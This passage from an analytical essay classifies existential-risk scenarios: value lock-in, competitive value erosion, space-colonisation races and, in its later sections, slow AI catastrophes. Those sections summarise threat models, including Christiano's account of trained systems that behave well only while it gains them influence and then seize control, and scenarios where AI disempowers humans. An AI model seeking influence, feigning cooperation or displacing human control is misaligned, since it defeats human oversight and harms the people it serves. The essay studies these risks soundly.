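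However, a perfect copy of a set of values does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. An AI has to learn about the world to govern it, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human goals seem to be, learning could change them. Error correction would not prevent this, because the computer would be processing the data correctly.

Finnveden and colleagues propose to check experienced systems against fresh copies of the original. The rulers could wake several copies, brief each differently and see whether they agree. A briefing still has to explain the new world to a mind that knows only the old one, and it may be unclear whether a surprising verdict corrupts the original values or applies them correctly. Madison and Hamilton, for example, wrote most of *The Federalist* between them, but disagreed within a few years about whether the constitution permitted a national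 bank.

A regime that feared drift enough could forbid philosophy, avoid any argument that had confused its machines, and stop technical progress to prevent new dilemmas. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about this kind of stability, which they think could last for millions of years. But a regime that stopped technical progress before it could leave Earth would die with the planet. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and some luck in avoiding stronger aliens.

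The argument also depends on people being able to build an AI that reliably shares its makers' goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant regime would need only an easier version of this. Human-level machines would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive because the regime would not allow competitors to build better ones. They add that if people fail even at this, the likely result is rule by AI systems with other goals, not a return to ordinary politics.

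Supporters of the argument have acknowledged its weaknesses. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls its author's earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, is much more thorough, but its authors still concede they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

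### Whether anyone would make it permanent

Even if an unrecoverable dystopia is feasible, it may be unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change. A dictator might also reflect and give up power, although MacAskill thinks this is less likely when nobody dares to argue with the dictator.

Ord's definition of lock-in fits poorly when a ruler could relent but never does. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Ord describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change", but an immortal dictator could change them at any time. Finnveden and colleagues instead say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when the range of likely outcomes shrinks sharply, no matter who has the power to alter it. Their definition fits the dictator better, but it also covers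 good outcomes, and it would include a thoughtful society that had made up its mind.

Rulers could keep power permanently without planning to at the start. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. With a 10% chance of failing at each step, the government would have a 17% chance of lasting a million years, which takes seventeen steps, and a 6% chance of lasting a billion. If its chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each step, it would have an 81% chance of never falling.

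The result of this calculation depends mostly on the doubling, which no past government has managed for long. Technology might change that, but anyone who claims permanence should explain what the rulers would do in each period to make the next one twice as secure. Caplan considers a much less permanent scenario, a world regime that lasts a thousand years or more, which would be horrible but might still be recoverable.

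Finnveden and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect lock-in of some kind. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Similar reasoning made permanent stagnation look unlikely, because a plateau with a constant chance of ending will end. However, a permanent state might be a just democracy as easily as a tyranny, so the argument supports expecting lock-in but not dystopia in particular.

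### Who may call it a dystopia

A claim that a future has little value is easiest to defend when the people living in it would agree. Most people in an enforced dystopia, and everyone in an undesired one, would rather live differently. Bostrom gives an example that he expects few to dispute, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused.

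A desired dystopia has no such support. In Bostrom's example of a wish-granting genie, everyone might agree on what to ask for, so nobody would need to impose the wish on anyone else, and humanity could still choose badly. Better technology and fairer politics would not help, because the genie can already grant the wish and everyone already agrees on it.

An outside critic who calls the result a dystopia needs a theory of value, and that theory may be the mistaken one. Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to the values of a particular group. They would study the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. This separation works well enough for extinction and collapse, which researchers can describe without evaluating, but not for dystopia. Someone who sets ethics aside can study how stable a regime is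 but has no grounds for calling it a catastrophe.

A critic often doesn't need a complete theory of value. If rulers designed their subjects to approve of them, the approval is poor evidence that the subjects are well off. The inhabitants may also be wrong about a fact. Suppose that people gradually replaced themselves with machines that they wrongly believed to be conscious. Bostrom, in a passage quoted on the EA Forum, calls such a world an "uninhabited society". Those who chose it would have made a mistake by their own standards. The hardest case is a society that formed its wishes freely, knew all the facts and still chose badly, because the critic can then rely only on a moral argument that the inhabitants reject.

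### Moral uncertainty and open options

Bostrom argues that people can have reason to avoid an outcome without knowing that it is bad. He imagines an event whose only significant effect is to reduce biodiversity. If people are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would not be good, they have reason to prevent the loss. He therefore counts moral uncertainty as a source of existential risk.

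This reasoning does not directly apply to a desired dystopia, since its supporters think it would be very good and that refusing it would be the disaster. Uncertainty is a better argument against making the choice irrevocable. Suppose people think a proposed future has an 80% chance of being nearly ideal and a 20% chance of being worthless. If they lock it in now, they can expect about 80% of the ideal value. If they wait until they know, they could get nearly all of it, and on Bostrom's cosmic timescale the delay would lose almost none of that value.

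Waiting is also risky, because somebody else may make the choice first. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance that a worse group takes over and ruins everything is below 20%. MacAskill notes that people of every political persuasion could reason this way. A liberal may feel reckless for allowing the possibility of a fascist regime, and a fascist may feel the same about liberal democracy. If each group thinks it is more likely to lose to the other than to be wrong, both will try to make the choice first.

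Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which institutions resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. For instance, basic rights might be permanent while most other questions stayed open. Such institutions would need many of the same mechanisms as a permanent tyranny, so their safety would depend on who wrote the exceptions and whether anybody could later remove them.

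Bostrom's account of how to keep options open makes the difficulty worse. He wants humanity to gain wisdom, technology and the ability to solve global coordination problems without corrupting its values. He warns that without better coordination, someone may discover an easily made weapon that no society could survive, and that preventing this might require worldwide surveillance or restrictions on dangerous knowledge. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will lead people to accept a world government that turns out to be the greater danger. He grants that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. They disagree about how often such warnings are true, and a government has to decide before anyone can check.

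### Lost value and vast suffering

Defining a dystopia as a civilization without most of its possible value doesn't account for how much anyone suffers. A world of unconscious machines contains no suffering, whereas Orwell's rulers promise progress "towards more pain", and Caplan wonders whether an eternity under them would be worse than extinction.

Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0. A dystopia of lost value might be worth 1, and one of vast suffering −100. Ord's class can include both, but they call for different priorities. Preventing extinction is a slight gain if the alternative is worth 1, but a terrible mistake if the alternative is certain to be worth −100. The dystopia of suffering also falls about twice as far short of the good future as the dystopia of lost value does.

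Who comes to power affects the two dangers differently. MacAskill thinks that people who fight their way to world dictatorship are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. A well-meaning government with mistaken values probably wouldn't, but it could waste just as much of humanity's potential.

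However, a society can contain vast suffering without a cruel ruler or an unhappy public. The EA Forum's entry counts the wishes of the "actors" living in a dystopia, and those who suffer may not be among them. It suggests that the lives of some animals bred for food already show aspects of a dystopian future. Most people accept how these animals are treated, and the animals have no say in it. Finnveden and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own proposals, in which a stable institution would constantly test its AI systems and reset them to earlier versions. If those systems can suffer, the testing and resetting that protects a society's values could be the worst thing in that society, even if every citizen were free and content.

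## Judging a claim that competition will erode what people value

In an evolutionary whimper, those who spend resources on the things people value gradually lose ground to those who do not, even though technology keeps improving and nobody seizes power. The result could have as little value as any tyranny, and there would be no ruler to overthrow. To be convincing, such a claim has to show that competition would put people who keep spending on what they value at a disadvantage, and that they would end up with very little.

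In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) compares the process to Spiegelman's monster, a strain of RNA that outcompeted the original strands by shedding everything it didn't need to copy itself. Sotala expects technology to loosen the constraints on human bodies and minds, which will tempt people to discard whatever those constraints had made necessary. People who refuse may lose out to those who discard it. Most replies to the argument depend on people and their successors being able to foresee where the process leads and make agreements with their rivals, which RNA can't do.

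### Bostrom's eleven links

Bostrom set out the argument in an appendix to his 2002 paper and called it a "suggestive narrative", not a proof. It centers on "hobbyists", who devote some of their resources to activities that are not as productive as possible.

| Link | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution need not lead to more complex life, and the human case is weak evidence that it does | Empirical |
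| 2 | Humans are still evolving, but over many generations | Empirical |
| 3 | Human evolution is slow mainly because human reproduction is slow | Empirical |
| 4 | Uploads and machine intelligences could copy and redesign themselves quickly, so they could evolve quickly | Empirical |
| 5 | The activities people value may not be the most productive, so hobbyists risk losing out | Empirical and evaluative |
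| 6 | A group can lose relatively (a shrinking share) or absolutely (shrinking possessions, then extinction) | Conceptual |
| 7 | With nearly perfect property rights, hobbyists lose only relatively; this is a whimper if the lost potential is great enough | Empirical and evaluative |
| 8 | Without such rights, hobbyists may die out | Empirical |
| 9 | The only remedy may be to change the pressures, for instance by taxing everyone who is not a hobbyist | Empirical |
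| 10 | Societies that decline to do this would outcompete those that do, so the remedy may require a singleton | Empirical |
| 11 | Without a singleton, a whimper may follow if competition does not favour what people value | Empirical and evaluative |

Someone who thinks that whatever wins a competition deserves to win could accept every empirical claim in the table and still see no catastrophe. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) counters this view with the example of a plague that kills all mammals. The pathogens would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

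The 2004 paper is a fuller version of the appendix. It argues against what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably continue to lead somewhere good because it has already produced minds, reason and civilization. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose before anyone could wonder about its origins, everyone who did wonder would live on one of the other planets and see a long record of success. The rise of intelligence on Earth is therefore poor evidence that such success is common. This argument does not explain away the recent gains in health and income, because people could have existed and wondered about their origins without them.

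Bostrom instead argues that those gains exist because human desires have not caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, yet few men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, so the economy grows faster than the population and average income rises. If technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would probably close the gap, for instance by giving people a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to contraception. Culture might close it sooner. Among the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, the average woman has nine children.

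Uploads could close the gap almost at once. If one upload and all its copies each made a copy every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No welfare system could guarantee them all an income, even if the economy grew spectacularly. Expansion into space would not help for long, because a civilization spreading at the speed of light gains resources roughly in proportion to the square of the time, while a freely copying population grows exponentially. Income would fall towards the level that barely covers the cost of running a mind, leaving nothing for hobbies. This part of the argument is strong if such minds are possible and nobody limits their copying.

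### What competition might remove

Link 5 is much less certain, because nobody knows what will be productive in a world of artificial minds. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", one of two scenarios in the 2004 paper, uploads buy more and more of their mental work from specialised modules, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. An upload that insists on doing this work itself is less efficient, like a person who knits her own cardigans. If the most efficient arrangement is a network of modules with no humanlike mind in it, the economy could flourish without any conscious beings to enjoy it.

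Bostrom grants that modules might work well only when closely fitted together in groups about as capable as a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this, because the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also requires that a competitor can save money by dropping consciousness. If every sufficiently capable mind is conscious, competition cannot remove consciousness without also removing the ability that makes the mind useful.

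In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but do nothing except "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Humour, friendship, art and sport disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. The dispute here is more about values. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of underperforming. A world of frightened workers could be worse than an empty one. Someone who cares only about pleasure might not object to a world of joyful workers, but for Bostrom it would still lack most of what gives life value.

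Play and display might survive if they remained useful as signals. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a fit bird can sustain it, and human jokes, poems and parties may similarly advertise qualities that are hard to observe directly. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, many such displays serve to attract mates, and artificial minds may not reproduce sexually. Second, an auditor could inspect a mind and certify its qualities using fewer resources, much as a bank prefers to see a borrower's account statements rather than a Rolex. Third, signals can use up resources and still be worthless in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

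### Relative and absolute loss

If competition does favour the wrong things, how much is lost depends on the size of the disadvantage and on who can take what from whom. Suppose hobbyists and maximizers start with equal wealth. The maximizers reinvest everything and grow continuously at 5% a year. The hobbyists spend a tenth of their returns on what they value and grow at 4.5%. After t years, the hobbyists' share of all wealth is 1 / (1 + e^(0.005t)).

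| Years | Hobbyists' share | Their holdings if wealth grows freely | Their holdings if total wealth is fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Starting level | 50 |
| 100 | 38% | 90 times the start | 38 |
| 500 | 7.6% | 5.9 billion times the start | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 3.5 × 10^19 times the start | 0.7 |

If wealth grows freely, the hobbyists become fabulously rich and fall behind only relative to the maximizers. If the total is fixed and the maximizers expand at the hobbyists' expense, the same decline in share leads to the hobbyists' extinction. A hobbyist population of five billion, half of a fixed total of ten billion, would fall below one member after about 4,600 years.

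In a 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that the purely relative loss might or might not be a whimper, depending on the details. But in a 2004 paper he called it a disaster, because the maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that the hobbyists could have put to better use.

The earlier view fits a world of unlimited resources better, since the hobbyists there lose nothing they own and gain every year. But such growth cannot continue, and in a finite world the hobbyists' share when it stops is what matters. They grow at nine tenths of the maximizers' rate, so each time the maximizers' wealth increases ten-billion-fold, the ratio of hobbyist to maximizer wealth falls by a factor of ten. Faster growth would stop sooner but leave the final shares unchanged.

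Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, while the Sun emits about 4 × 10^26. If wealth is proportional to energy and growth ends when someone uses all the Sun's light, the hobbyists finish with about 4% of it. If the maximizers' share is worthless, this is a drastic loss by the 90% standard that Greaves suggests, even compared with the hobbyists' original half. If the maximizers' share is a tenth as valuable per unit of wealth as the hobbyists' own, the outcome is worth about 14% of what a world of hobbyists would achieve, so the loss falls short of 90%. The fraction of returns that hobbyists give up to live well matters even more. If they had to give up only a hundredth, they would finish with about 42%.

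Secure property rights help most once growth has stopped. The hobbyists can then spend all their income and still keep their share, because the maximizers have nothing left to expand into. Without such rights, the maximizers can use their greater wealth to take the rest, by force or, as Bostrom adds, by influencing governments to pass laws that favour them. Property rights do not protect resources that nobody owns yet, which include almost everything outside the solar system.

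### The race for unclaimed stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) models the competition for those resources to find out what selection would do to a civilization that spreads from star to star. In his model, a colony settles at an "oasis" such as a star, grows for a while, and launches seeds towards new oases. The first seed to arrive gets the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to a place nobody has reached.

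A colony's expected number of successors at the frontier is its resources at launch, minus fixed overhead, divided by the resources each seed requires and by the number of seeds needed for one to survive the journey. If a colony had a million units of resources, each seed required 1,000, and one seed in a thousand survived, it would leave one successor. If one seed in a hundred survived, it would leave ten. But a rival could launch earlier, with a tenth of the resources, and still leave one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and reach the best oases first. At a stable frontier, therefore, no colony has a surplus, because colonists have converted every surplus into speed, and any colony that used resources for something else would fall behind.

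Hanson compares the frontier of colonization to a wildfire that consumes easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Colonists racing to expand would pass over resources that cannot support rapid growth. He wanted to explain how colonists could have passed through this part of the universe and left so much unused. One survey of 230 nearby stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. This does not confirm his model, because we would expect the same result if no colonists had ever come.

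Bostrom cites Hanson for the danger that selection will favour replicators that spend everything on further probes. But if the race to colonise space leaves most resources untouched, somebody could still use them well, and the race might not be an existential catastrophe. In Hanson's model few colonists stay to use them, because he assumes that those who fall behind keep the frontier's preferences and hurry to catch up. He acknowledges that slower waves of settlers with different preferences might follow, and that he has not analysed them in detail.

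The race also needs many generations to select its winners. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model of long-range colonization that needs few generations. The paper notes that the long-range model was not designed for speed, so competition might still change the colonists' strategies. But the number of generations matters a great deal. A type of colonist that leaves 1% more successors than its rivals gains only about 10% on them in ten generations, but a factor of about 10^43 in ten thousand.

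In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 assumptions describe one extreme, where colonists are diverse or changeable and are free to act on their own preferences.

### Waiting to spend

The growth example assumes that hobbyists spend as they go. A third group could share the hobbyists' values but reinvest everything for 500 years. If all three groups started equal, this patient group would grow as fast as the maximizers and end up about twelve times as rich as the hobbyists. Everything the hobbyists had spent by then would be less than 1% of what the patient group owned. On this view, competition puts impatient groups at a disadvantage whatever their values, and anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to compete hard now and enjoy the results later.

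The same reply applies to the race for the stars. A probe could carry instructions to settle down and create good lives once the race is over. The instructions would take up little space compared with the engines, fuel and machinery. If they slowed the probe by one part in a billion, it would fall only ten light years behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Patient colonists would not have the preferences Hanson assumes for those who fall behind, because they would want to race only while it was useful.

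This is a strong objection to the claim that good values must lose, but it does not show that they will prevail, because a patient sadist would do as well as a patient humanitarian. Patient colonists would also have to use up as many resources as their rivals during the race, so they would protect their share while adding to the waste. And some of what people value is risky to postpone. Friends who put off their friendship for 500 years have to survive that long, and a mind that gives up consciousness to save money has to trust an unconscious successor to restore it.

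Bostrom considers a related reply, that individuals in a free market would strike the right balance between investing and enjoying the proceeds. He doubts this partly because property may be insecure, a problem that a patient group would also face. The first to stop investing in defence may lose everything to those who continue.

He also doubts that values would survive the wait, since a mind's goals may change as it learns. He suggests that an upload could leave a copy of itself in charge, with the power to reverse changes the original would have rejected. That power has to expire eventually, or the copy will block every improvement it cannot understand.

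His remaining doubt is about free riders. A million people might all want hobbyists to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make hardly any difference, so each spends the money on something else and the hobbyists disappear. This problem affects people who care about the future in general more than those who want resources for their own plans.

### Agreements and a singleton

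If patience is not enough, rivals might agree to stop competing in harmful ways. Animals in the same niche cannot bargain, so ecologists expect the less efficient species to die out. Bostrom thinks advanced minds might do better. With technology that reads and controls motives, they could prove that they had permanently joined an alliance. Hobbyists could offer their support before a war, when every side needed allies, and the winning alliance would be unable to abandon them afterwards. He calls this a detour, because the survivors would fight a destructive war to reach the kind of settlement they could have made without one. The winning alliance would also be a singleton, since it could enforce basic laws on everyone.

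Banning dangerous types of mind would not achieve the same result. New types could arise through learning or unexpected combinations of modules, and a society that prevented them all would have to forbid experiment and stay as it was. Some people alive today would probably be happy to copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

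Bostrom prefers to change what competition rewards. In the growth example, a 5% tax on the maximizers' returns, paid to the hobbyists, would initially make both groups grow at 4.75%. The maximizers could continue to do useful work, and the hobbyists' share of wealth would stop shrinking. But an equally rich society without the tax would grow at 5%, and after 1,000 years the taxed society would own only 7.6% of their combined wealth. Local policy delays the loss but leaves societies competing with each other, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton can control evolution.

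A singleton could be a democratic world government, an alliance of states, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement, and it need not run people's lives. It could keep control of distant colonies by delaying expansion until it had the technology to reliably give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws. Bostrom admits that creating a singleton might also increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. He therefore separates the question of what to promote today from the question of what would prevent the whimper.

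Assadi challenges the claim that only a world government could stop harmful competition. Strong coordination among many powers could also stop it, as could weapons that gave defenders a large advantage. In the growth example, strong defence lets the community keep what it already has, so it loses only relative to others, but does not secure it a share of anything it has yet to claim.

### Value erosion and AI

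According to Assadi, competition among digital minds could change values quickly, but AGI with stable goals could preserve them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman finds a similar tension among uploads. Competition might favour groups of related copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. These groups could be more likely to override human values, but their unity could also help solve global coordination problems.

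Assadi separates two ideas that Bostrom's argument combines. An "evolutionary future" is one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. "Value erosion" is the narrower case in which competition permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Assadi lists Bostrom, Hanson and the political scientist Allan Dafoe among the relatively few writers who have considered evolutionary futures at length.

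The main historical example is agriculture. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, and the geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

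Agriculture is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life most people would have refused, but much weaker evidence that competition erodes what people value, since farming also made cities, writing and science possible. A hunter-gatherer who predicted that farming would make people hungrier and sicker would have been right for a long time but wrong about the distant future.

Modern societies often do things that put them at a disadvantage, which is a possible objection to the claim. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. People can tolerate inefficiency while incomes are far above subsistence, and technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the practices best suited to each stage. If growth and invention slow down, competition may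 become stricter again. It could then hold the world in one efficient pattern indefinitely. Or it might change what people want, so that by the time they had a chance to choose the future, they would already have different values.

Assadi also proposes a way to set a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when world government, strong coordination and strong defence are all absent, then it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. Assadi concludes that only a set of highly confident beliefs could justify dismissing the possibility. But the belief about each condition need not be extreme, since a 78% chance for each lowers the limit to about 1%. A 78% chance is harder to justify for the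 later conditions, because a world that has failed to form a government may also be bad at coordinating.

Even an accurate lower limit would apply to futures that nobody chose, which are not necessarily bad. It also depends on the assumption that unrestrained competition always determines the outcome, but patient agents might prevent that. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be, and warns that trying to stop value erosion may be futile or increase other risks.

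## Placing slow AI scenarios in the older classes

Since 2019 several AI researchers have described slow catastrophes that begin when ordinary firms, governments and households hand their work to machines. Such a scenario may end in a collapse, in the gradual extinction of humans, or in a rich civilization where people have no influence. Each of these endings belongs to a different class in the typologies of 2002, 2013 and 2020.

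### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what he expects if people fail to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. He divides the failure into two parts, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The whimper scenario starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Because machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, it helps the campaign win Bob's vote much more than it helps Bob decide how to use it.

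Institutions therefore get better at pursuing stand-ins for what people care about. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors who try to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they are succeeding. For a while people notice these problems and correct them. As society becomes harder to understand, they have to hand the corrections to machines as well, and eventually millions of systems with simple goals work against any large reform. Christiano thinks there may never be a definite point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a time.

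People eventually lose the ability to influence where society is going. By the time civilization spreads through the stars, human values are only one fairly weak force among many. In Bostrom's original terms, this looks more like a shriek, in which posthumanity arrives in a very narrow form, than a whimper, in which a posthuman civilization arises and then decays, because people lose control before civilization reaches the stars. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme it is a flawed realization, and in Ord's scheme it is an unrecoverable dystopia.

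All of these placements assume that the loss is drastic, but Christiano does not say how weak human values would become. If a tenth of civilization's resources were still used according to human values, and everything else was worthless, the loss would be 90%, the threshold Greaves suggests. If the rest had some value, the loss would be below that threshold.

Christiano's bang begins when training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as good behaviour gains them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail, their failures disturb others, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating because they now gain more by taking control. This differs from Bostrom's bang, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct, because powerful machines remain and perhaps many people do too. Christiano also describes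 a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that nothing obeys it.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why the loss would be permanent. He compared AI systems to employees. Once society has delegated its work to 100 billion of them, people have no other way to get it done, and the system is powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to go back. The system's power matters more for permanence, because people who depended on machines could still retrain over a generation or two, though with great hardship, if the machines did not stop them.

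### Automated companies and dependent people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In the best-known scenario, fully automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later version by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, competition pushes companies to automate their internal work and to prefer automated trading partners, because both make them faster. People cannot agree on when to slow down or by how much. Once the companies form a closed loop of automated production and trade, they need neither human workers nor human customers and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Elsewhere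 Critch suggests that people would then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three.

Ord classes this as extinction. In Bostrom's 2002 scheme it is not a bang, because there is no sudden disaster and the machines may themselves be intelligent life that originated on Earth. In his 2013 scheme the class depends on how capable the machines are, although the people they displace die out either way. If the machines can do science and pass on a culture, "humanity" in Bostrom's broad sense survives, and a mature machine economy that benefits nobody is a flawed realization. If they are a collection of narrow systems that break down soon after the last human dies, the outcome is human extinction.

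Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside discussed a milder prospect, enfeeblement, in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. In this scenario, people delegate so many tasks to machines that they lose the ability to run their own affairs and depend on the machines for everything. This resembles Kaczynski's good shepherd, with a machine as the shepherd.

The end state is hard to classify because dependence is compatible with a long and pleasant life. If people never developed further and the machines did not count as posthuman, the end state would be a crunch. If the machines brought technology to maturity, its class in the 2013 scheme would depend on how they used that technology. Under Ord's scheme, it would be a dystopia only if life under the machines had little value. Enfeeblement alone is a weak reason to expect permanence, since people can usually relearn forgotten skills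 if they have teachers or books and nobody stops them.

### Accumulation and the final trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a superintelligence that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, by seizing every resource it can reach. An accumulative risk builds from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

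On one path, a single superintelligence reaches every part of society at once, and each gain makes it harder to stop. On the other, accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads along particular connections, such as from financial markets to governments. These effects reinforce each other, and society becomes less able to correct them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" for its combination of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and the infringement of rights. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Forged recordings have made it hard to know what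 is true, household devices have become entry points for criminals, and rival American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People riot, and because they no longer trust what they hear, governments cannot restore order. Hospitals and communications fail. Countries absorbed in their own crises cannot help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

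So this slow path still includes a dramatic event, the cyberattack. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", and treats this as a statement of the decisive view. But the cyberattack could be the decisive event in Ord's sense, even though it would have done much less harm to a healthier society.

Much of the danger can come before the trigger. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack on this scale. A healthy society that fails to recover from one attack in a hundred has about a 98% chance of avoiding collapse for fifty years, compared with 28% for a weakened society that fails to recover from one in two. On the expected-value definition, most of the loss would occur while society was weakening, perhaps without a single blackout.

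If some people survive but never rebuild, the outcome is a crunch in the 2002 scheme, permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) in the 2013 scheme, and probably an unrecoverable collapse in Ord's. If the wars kill everyone and leave no intelligent machines, the outcome is a bang, even though it took decades to develop.

Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest on permanence. She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect that a collapse would be worldwide, but it does not explain why survivors would fail to rebuild, which is essential to any claim of permanent collapse. Economies also recovered from the pandemic. Her argument is a stronger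 case for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and she allows for a weaker reading of her hypothesis that concerns only catastrophic risk.

The distinction is still useful for policy. Kasirzadeh compares controlling decisive risks to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

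### Disempowerment without a trigger

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture that ruins its members tends to disappear with them.

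AI that does nearly every job better and more cheaply would end this dependence. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Workers and employers would stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, even before the machines could do the work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would resemble today's oil states, which do not need their citizens' taxes and so can give those citizens less attention.

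Each change would make the others harder to resist. For example, companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising in favour of further automation. Remedies might only move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy necessities, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end states. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are producing more elaborate art than ever but are marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, or in the worst case die out, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because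 the state has come to see them as a security risk.

The same process can therefore lead to outcomes in several classes. Ord would call a miserable human population in a rich machine economy an unrecoverable dystopia, and Bostrom would call it a flawed realization if technology had matured. If the population dwindled to nothing, Ord would call it extinction. A machine-run state that pursued only its own survival might ban new technology as a threat, which would be permanent stagnation.

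Relative disempowerment is the hardest case to judge. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody becomes worse off than today. Suppose the economy grew a thousandfold and people directed 1% of it. They would control ten times as much as the whole world now produces, while the other 99% would serve other purposes. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the value of those purposes. If the machines were conscious and lived well, much of the value might survive. If they instead ran vast computations in pursuit of goals that mean nothing to humans, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, nearly all of it would be lost.

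### Whether machines can be posthuman

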